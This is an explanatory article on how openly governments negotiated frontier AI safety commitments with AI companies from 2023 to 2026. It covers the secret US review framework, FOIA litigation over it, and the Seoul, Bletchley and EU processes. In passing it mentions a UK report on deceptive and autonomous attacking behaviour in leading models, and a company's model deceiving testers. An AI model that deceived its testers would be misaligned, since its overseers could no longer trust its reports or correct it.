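# Transparency of private talks between governments and AI companies on frontier AI safety commitments

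## What these consultations are and what can be disclosed about them

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met representatives of the leading American AI companies to go over new rules for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Neither the public nor the companies that weren't invited saw the rules, and the White House did not intend to publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

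Since 2023, governments have dealt with AI companies over safety largely by obtaining promises about how the companies will test, secure and release their models. They have done this mostly in private talks, outside the procedures that govern laws and regulations, and only some of the results are public. Defenders of closed talks argue that companies speak more freely in private and that some facts about AI models are dangerous to publish. Critics reply that private access lets companies shape the rules in their own favour, and that outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep their promises.

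Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Governments watch these models and companies because new abilities tend to appear there first. These include dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable serious harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Anthropic at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to the news report *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

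Officials who want to act on the idea need a more precise definition, and the public has not yet seen one. The August rules apply to a "covered frontier model". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people with knowledge of the meetings, reports that this means a closed-source model (one that its maker does not let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The same people said the text does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

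A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company to a government, public or private, that no law requires the company to make or keep. The best-known American examples date from July 2023, when President Joe Biden secured commitments from seven companies. TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to meet them. A company may still feel that it has little choice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that once the White House decides a model poses a national security risk, the company has no room to refuse. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, and the company had to take both offline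 for more than two weeks.

### Informal consultation and formal rulemaking

Informal consultation covers talks between officials and companies outside any procedure that requires notice, a public record or equal access. The natural comparison is with formal rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency makes regulations that bind people. In the United States the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic steps. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then send in comments, usually over a month or two, and the agency keeps them in a file that the public can read. When it issues the final rule, the agency must explain its reasons and answer the significant comments. A person whom the rule harms can go to court and argue that the agency ignored evidence in the file, and judges do strike down rules on that ground. (American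 lawyers, confusingly, call this procedure "informal rulemaking" and keep "formal" for a rarer kind with trial-like hearings. In ordinary usage "formal" only means that the law prescribes the steps.)

Informal consultation has none of the requirements of notice-and-comment rulemaking. Officials choose whom to invite, can change the text between meetings without telling anyone else, and don't have to answer anyone in writing. Informal consultation is also faster. The executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design the review rules, whereas a regulation that goes through notice and comment often takes more than a year.

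Officials who are drafting a regulation also talk to companies, often long before they publish anything, and few people would want them to write technical rules without asking the engineers who build the technology. But in rulemaking a public stage follows, at which outsiders can read the proposal and object before it takes effect. A voluntary commitment may have no such stage, and American law does not require one. An agreement that binds nobody is not a regulation, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 in any case exempts general statements of policy and matters of military or foreign affairs from public comment. Trump's June 2 order expressly ruled out reading the framework as a mandatory licensing or approval scheme, as 高 noted, so it remains voluntary.

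Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit suing to obtain the August rules, gave the court an article warning that a process that depends on White House discretion could become the permanent system for governing frontier AI, with no input from developers, researchers or the public.

### Six things that can be open or closed

Calls for "transparency" about these talks can mean quite different things. There are at least six, and a government can decide on each separately:

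1. That a meeting took place: its date, its host and its general subject.
2. Who attended: the officials and the companies, and so also who was missing.
3. The agenda and papers: drafts, slides and briefing notes.
4. The positions each side took: what each company asked for, offered or refused, and how officials replied.
5. The agreed text: the commitment or framework itself, with any terms for taking part.
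6. The safety evidence and test results: what a model can do, how testers found out, and which safeguards failed.

On August 3, 2026, the day before the White House meeting, an official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) that the rules were final and the meeting would happen, but gave no details of what the rules contained. An official also declined to say who would attend. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the White House was withholding the contents, who had seen them, and when companies would start to use them.

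Governments can disclose who took part in a consultation without disclosing what was said. In September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages of records on the framework. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the records identified two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, as parties to the discussion, but that officials had blacked out almost everything else. The names of companies at the August meeting became public through the press instead. 高 listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among more than ten companies.

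A withheld document can also be partly disclosed. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release the framework but had to describe it. The description, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), revealed the document's title ("Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"), date (July 31, 2026) and length (seven pages).

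Positions are the hardest of the six to establish, because companies also have public ones. OpenAI has called for a single national standard from Congress. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models, and Google has proposed an independent body to check voluntary audits. There is only hearsay about whether any of them argued the same way in the closed meeting. Sources told Axios that open-source models had come up, but would not elaborate.

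The text of a commitment can also be public while the talks behind it stay private. Anyone can read the July 2023 commitments and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding document that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, but neither text shows which company wanted a stronger clause and which one had it removed. The June 2 order is also public, but under its terms the process for measuring models' hacking abilities is classified. Britain has published more of this kind of evidence. Shortly before the August meeting, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, issued a report on deceptive and autonomous attacking behaviour in leading models.

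How something became public also matters, because an official release commits the government to a version of events and a leak does not. The official account of August 4 was that the framework was complete, but 高 cited reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting and that it was unclear whether the text was final.

Disputes over secrecy usually concern only some of the six. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework. Semafor reported that their letter referred to the government's duty to share "the parameters of the process" for reviewing models. Officials could meet that demand by publishing the agreed text, without releasing any test results. Protect Democracy's original request covered the text, the participants, the terms for taking part in a related programme, and the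 legal authority for both schemes, but not test results. The arguments for secrecy seem strongest for a model's hacking abilities, and they do not automatically justify withholding a list of companies.

### Four terms

Candour is a company's willingness to tell officials unwelcome facts about its systems, for instance that a safeguard failed or that a model deceived its testers. A company can be candid with officials without telling the public anything, and it can also publish a great deal while leaving out the worst facts.

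Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence steers public decisions towards its own interest and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials depend on the industry for information, or hear one side so often that its view comes to seem like common sense. During the Biden administration Bruce Schneier, who lectures in public policy at Harvard, told TechTarget that the leading AI companies were "making the rules". In the same article David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared rules that would favour the existing big companies. Both were talking about a risk. To show that capture has happened, a critic would have to show that the industry's influence changed a decision for the worse from the public's point of view.

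An ex parte contact (Latin for "from one side") is a communication with a decision-maker about a pending decision, made without the other interested parties present. An example is a judge discussing a lawsuit over dinner with one of the litigants. The term fits AI talks imperfectly. A lawsuit has known parties and an expected decision, but talks about a voluntary commitment may have neither, so it is unclear who counts as an absent party and when restrictions on ex parte contact would start to apply.

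A record is segregable if officials can release its harmless parts while withholding the sensitive ones. If two paragraphs of a ten-page paper describe how to break into a power company's network, the other nine and a half pages may be harmless. Department of Justice guidance quotes the American rule: "Any reasonably segregable portion of a record shall be provided" to the person who asked for it. The department has also explained that, since Congress amended the provision, agencies must mark how much they have deleted.

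### How a freedom-of-information request works

Many countries have laws that give people a legal right to request unpublished government records. In the United States, anyone, citizen or not, can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency typically has 20 working days to respond, according to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*. The agency searches its files and releases what it finds, except for information it withholds under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom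 of Information Act (FOIA)* (2020) explained. However, an official who released classified material would break other laws.

A requester who is refused records normally appeals within the agency and then sues. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court. In court, the agency must justify its refusal, and the judge may read the disputed records in private and can order the agency to release any that it improperly withheld. To let the requester contest the withholding of records they cannot see, agencies usually supply a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and the exemption the agency claims for it.

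Protect Democracy went through most of these stages in 12 weeks. On August 7, 2026, it sent requests to four agencies and asked for expedited handling. The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on September 1. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, under Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. A week after the refusal, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

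Refusals this complete are rare. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies decided 824,767 requests in fiscal year 2025 by applying the exemptions. They released the records in full in 18.9 percent of these cases, in part in 74.8 percent, and not at all in 6.3 percent. The comparison is loose, though, because the Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, and about 61 percent of the exemptions cited concerned personal privacy, while 0.21 percent concerned national security. Delay is much more common than total refusal. Simple requests took 49 days on average, and the backlog grew by 27 percent in a year to 339,671 requests.

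Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 is similar. It gives public authorities 20 working days to respond and lists exemptions, and requesters must complain to an independent commissioner before they can appeal to a tribunal.

FOIA also has gaps that matter for private talks. It excludes Congress, the federal courts and many White House offices, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources* page. It also excludes companies, so it does not reach their own meeting notes unless they give an agency a copy. Nor does FOIA require officials to take notes. If staff brief companies aloud and write nothing down, the agency will tell a later requester that it has no records. Agencies gave that answer, for various reasons, to about 30 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal 2025.

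## How voluntary commitments were negotiated, 2023 to 2025

The private talks of 2026 followed three years of similar talks in Washington, London, Seoul and Brussels. The public learned much more about some rounds than others.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden joined briefly. The White House (2023) published an account that named all 14 participants and listed three topics: openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and protection from attackers. By that account, the executives promised only to keep talking to the administration.

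Ben Buchanan, whom Biden named special adviser on AI the following month, later described a more specific purpose for the meeting. He told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the White House had brought the executives in "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". Officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, he said, and in July the companies came back with them. His account does not make clear who wrote the first draft or what either side gave up.

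A few other meetings are on record. According to the White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials held a follow-up session on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. Nothing public shows whether any of these people saw a draft. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments on the commitments and published their names.

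Reporters obtained a draft just before the announcement. According to Gulf News, it covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones. The final text covered only models more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Either someone narrowed the scope at the last moment or the reporter summarised the draft loosely. The White House did not publish the draft, so readers cannot tell which.

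On July 21 Biden announced the result with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) named the executive whom each one sent, among them Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies promised to:

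1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
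7. study social harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

The text has many qualifications. Companies must report their tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They don't have to mark the default voices of AI assistants as artificial. That exception is specific enough to suggest that a maker of voice assistants asked for it, but nothing public shows who did. Axios found no benchmarks for judging whether a company had met its pledges, and the White House could not give a timeline for outside checks. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, pointed out that the text called for outside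 oversight of AI systems without naming anyone to carry it out.

Gaps in a text can also hint at disagreement among its negotiators. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, notes that the companies agreed nothing about when a developer should let the public download a model. This is unsurprising, since Meta was doing so with some of its most advanced models while most of the others were reluctant. The paper also notes that the White House announced a promise to identify AI-generated content in general, but the detailed commitment covered only sound and images, not text. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether text was left out because marking it is technically hard or because somebody objected.

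Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope changed between July and September 2023, so that the commitments applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could have released many models without triggering any of the promises that refer to particular models. The September fact sheet did not mention the change, and it is unclear who asked for it.

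Later records have added little. The White House's *Visitor Logs* for 2023, which the administration posted under a voluntary policy, contain 843,216 entries. A patient reader could use them to trace who came to the building, but not who joined a call or sent an email. Drafts and emails from Biden's White House are out of reach for now, because nobody can request them under FOIA until January 20, 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. (The library may open some of them sooner.)

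FOIA requests to other parts of government have produced documents about Buchanan's hiring. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) reported that Georgetown University kept paying his salary, with federal reimbursement, after he joined the White House staff. His centre there drew nearly all its money from a foundation whose main funder had invested in Anthropic. The Examiner cautioned that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, and Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The documents do not cover the wording of the commitments.

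### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

While the White House was signing up companies, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hosted nine private AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. The senators wanted advice on legislation and did not ask companies for promises, so the forums produced no commitments. They are still a useful comparison because the same companies took part and the Senate disclosed the talks quite differently from the White House.

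Schumer had argued that ordinary hearings, in which senators question witnesses, would not work for AI. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that he wanted experts to talk to one another while senators listened. The organisers kept out the press and the public. At the opening session, only Schumer and the three colleagues he had chosen could ask questions or make remarks, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators still came to hear guests who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who objected to technology executives advising the Senate behind closed doors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*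 (2023).

After the first Senate AI Insight Forum, Schumer said the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*). He had designed the format, so his praise is weak evidence that it worked.

Outsiders still learned a good deal about the forums. The hosts published the guest lists, topics and participants' written statements, including those in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported much of the rest, based on interviews with people as they left. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to take 30 seconds or less to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the guests who answered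 zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the matter. After the ninth forum, on national security, the former defence official Michèle Flournoy recalled that technology firms had mostly pushed for changes that would make the Pentagon a better customer for their products.

The guest lists also let Miller check who was missing. Of the 21 guests at the ninth forum, two came from civil society groups and one from a trade union. Unions had supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums. Nobody can make the same count for the sessions in which the White House and the companies agreed on the text of the voluntary commitments.

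The four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page policy roadmap in May 2024, with a list of everyone who had attended the forums and links to their statements. But the senators had also drawn on off-the-record briefings, one of them classified, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* reported that civil rights and economic justice groups accused the senators of putting industry first. These groups could at least compare the roadmap with the industry guests' written statements.

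### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The British government wanted to test AI models itself, so it needed the companies to give it access. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. He sought a broader promise at the AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2.

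The British government was fairly open about the first day of the Bletchley summit. It published the list of invited governments and organisations, the programme, a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, and summaries of the round tables that gave the main points without attributing them to speakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a public statement about AI risk that contained no specific requests to companies. But more than 100 critics, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the event was closed-door and gave hardly any voice to the people most affected by AI.

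The promise of access came from a smaller session on the second day between companies and a group of mostly allied governments, without China. The public record of the session is a statement by Sunak as chair, which said that governments and companies would work together to test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. No company signed it, and it did not say how early companies would give access to a model, or to how much of it.

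Even the number of companies that made the promise is uncertain. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) put it at four, while Sunak's statement listed more than four companies as taking part in the session. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the promised pre-release access. Since no agreement was public, outsiders could not tell whether the three had broken their promise.

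The next summit, which Britain and South Korea ran on May 21 and 22, 2024, produced a formal text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Meetings were mostly online, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China sent officials, academics and company representatives in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed the commitments, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China, as well as the American companies. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

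The signatories went further than the seven companies had in Washington. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

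One paragraph of the Seoul commitments repeats all eight White House commitments in their original order, in places word for word. Nine of the 16 signatories had already accepted the White House commitments in 2023. The other seven, including Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu, had not, so whoever settled the wording in Washington also wrote part of what they signed in Seoul. This makes it more important that little is known about how that wording was drafted in mid-2023.

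The Seoul text also allows for further private talks. Companies are to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They promise to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Governments may receive details withheld from the public. Britain and South Korea did not publish successive drafts, so it is unclear whether those exceptions were there from the start or a company asked for them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

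### Testing agreements with the UK and US institutes

Besides a general promise of access, government testing of a model requires agreement on dates, security, what testers may see, and who may publish the results. The institutes that Britain and the United States set up after the Bletchley summit negotiated these terms privately with each company.

Buchanan said in June 2024 that companies had promised the US institute early access and that testing would start that summer. On August 29 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each agreement, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks. The press release did not include the agreements themselves. Readers could not learn from it how many days the testers would get, whether a company could veto publication, or what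 would happen if the testers found something alarming and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

Britain's AISI likewise tested models under voluntary arrangements with individual developers and did not publish the terms. The British government did publish two broader memoranda of understanding, with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both refer to cooperation with the institute, but they are mostly about using AI in public services and attracting investment, and neither contains the practical terms of testing.

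Some test results became public. The two institutes jointly published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. The reports covered the models' abilities in biology and hacking, among other things. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the US institute, by then called CAISI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had since fixed them. The institutes and companies released part of the test evidence but withheld the agreements, even though the case for secrecy seems strongest for dangerous capabilities and the agreements presumably contain few technical secrets.

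The agreements have still mattered politically. In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI cited developers' partnership with CAISI and the 2023 White House commitments as evidence that many building blocks of a federal safety framework already existed. Of the two, the public could read only the White House commitments.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

The European Union's process was more open, partly because it was based on a law. The AI Act, passed in 2024, places binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It also provides for a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign as a way to show that they meet those duties. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive), organised the drafting and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

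Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening plenary on September 30, 2024. Companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups could register. The chairs published a first draft in November, a second in December and a third in March 2025, and took written comments between drafts. The Commission published the final code on July 10, more than two months late. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

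Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access. They complained that companies could argue their case directly to the chairs, while other participants often had to type questions into an online tool and vote on them with emojis.

The Commission had defended the arrangement from the beginning. In its published questions and answers on the code, it described the model makers as the expected signatories, who would attend workshops in addition to the plenary. It promised to keep the discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to all plenary participants. Sharing minutes with a thousand people was more than Washington or Seoul offered. But people who only read the minutes could not respond to a company's argument while the chairs were hearing it,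 and the minutes were not meant for the general public.

Published drafts let outsiders see when the wording changed, which no other round revealed. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. Companies had also objected publicly. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta had called the code's requirements unworkable, and Kent Walker of Google had also criticised it.

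The order of events fits the claim that pressure from companies softened the code, but does not prove it. The chairs were weighing hundreds of written comments, and the drafts do not show whose comments led to which changes. To establish that, a researcher would need to compare the comments with the workshop minutes.

### What became public in each round

For each round, the table shows which of the six things a government can disclose became public. "Partly" means the public got some of the material, or got it without names.

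| Round | Meetings held | Who attended | Agenda and papers | Positions | Agreed text | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Main events | Main events | Topics only | No | Yes | No |
| Senate Insight Forums, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Topics only | Partly | No commitments made | No |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Chair's statement only | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Summit only | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
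| UK and US testing agreements, to 2025 | No | Parties only | No | No | No | Partly |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Yes | Partly | Yes, with drafts | Partly | Yes | No |

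## The unpublished US review framework and the published Accord of 2026

Officials in Washington, Seoul and Brussels published the promises that AI companies signed there between 2023 and 2025. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration wrote a framework for reviewing new AI models and refused to publish it. Two months later it agreed with six companies on a different text, the Accord, which President Trump posted online within a day. At least five of the six had attended the August briefing on the framework, so these companies were willing to make some promises in public.

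### The executive order of June 2

The framework began with Executive Order 14409. In an earlier, unsigned draft, companies would have submitted their models for review 90 days ahead, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order that Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

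1. A company that is developing a powerful model can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, or standard tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, decides whether the model is over the threshold.
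3. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as the month before its public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the gap between giving a model to the government and selling it widely could be much longer than a month.

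The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so companies can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that companies that join may face more probing questions about how they built and trained a model and what their own red-teaming found.

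Before deciding which models are covered, the NSA director must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although its CAISI unit had been testing frontier models since 2024. Commerce has a say only in the scheme's general design.

The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified American benchmarks with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. A developer in Europe can therefore check whether its model is likely to face the stricter duties, while one in the United States has to ask officials, who share their assessments only "as appropriate".

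Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with "broad stakeholder input".

### June: export controls and a halt to CAISI's reports

The order has no procedure for when officials find a model too dangerous to release. But the government used other powers the same month, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, identified them as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had put the models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. They then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again.

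This is legally consistent with the order, because Trump's statement about licences applies only to the section on frontier models, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. But any company deciding in August whether to join a voluntary review knew that the government had recently taken a competitor's products off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' compliance.

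Officials were reviewing models well before they had a framework. They worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Forlini thought the framework was probably an attempt to formalise these arrangements.

Meanwhile the public lost a source of official test results. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI had published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as recently as May 1, and its earlier research on DeepSeek had described serious security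 flaws. Budd argued that such findings help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

Budd's letter cites only the Journal's article as evidence of the instruction, and it does not establish whether the halt covered Chinese as well as American models. CAISI's position has since become less clear. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the unit's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence.

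### What came out of the August briefing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but was referring to the next steps after the text was complete. On this account, only those three competitors had a chance to change the wording.

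Reports differ on how many companies attended the August 4 briefing. The Yicai article by 高 said more than ten. Forlini's sources mentioned various smaller companies as well as the big ones. But a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios reported several staff-level meetings that day, so different companies may have heard different things. Nolan also reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The government has not named the participating companies.

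Most of what the public knows about the text comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Besides the vague definition of a covered model, which takes in only closed-source ones, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported several details:

- The framework expressly does not restrict open models once their makers have released them.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
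- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.
- Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be, and whether foreign governments could be among them.

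One leaked detail of the seven-page document is ambiguous, though the full text would presumably clarify it. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose access to its unreleased model while the government evaluated it, which would be a major concession because AI companies use their unreleased models internally. The sentence could equally refer to government employees. Trump's order supports that reading, because it requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a company's model.

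The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework, and policy specialists had expected to see at least some of it. An official told Axios that things can be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no reason for withholding the framework. Forlini could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' comments, or something else. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework.

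### The lawsuit

By then Protect Democracy had sued. Its complaint, filed in federal court in Washington on September 1, described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The same day, the group asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would take effect before the judge decided the whole case. Those who gave supporting statements included Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press.

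For a while the case seemed to be heading for a settlement over which records the government would produce. After the White House science office released its 132 heavily redacted pages in September, Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that she expected the two sides to agree on a production schedule very soon. On September 15 they filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) listed them:

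1. the text of the framework;
2. records that gave AI companies the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse;
3. documents identifying the trusted partners;
4. records showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The group no longer asked separately for the names of the developers who submit models, only for the trusted partners who receive them early.

The government's reply of October 30 came from the cyber director's office on behalf of all four defendants. Its Vaughn index had 30 entries in three groups:

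| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies: emails and one Commerce Department letter | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

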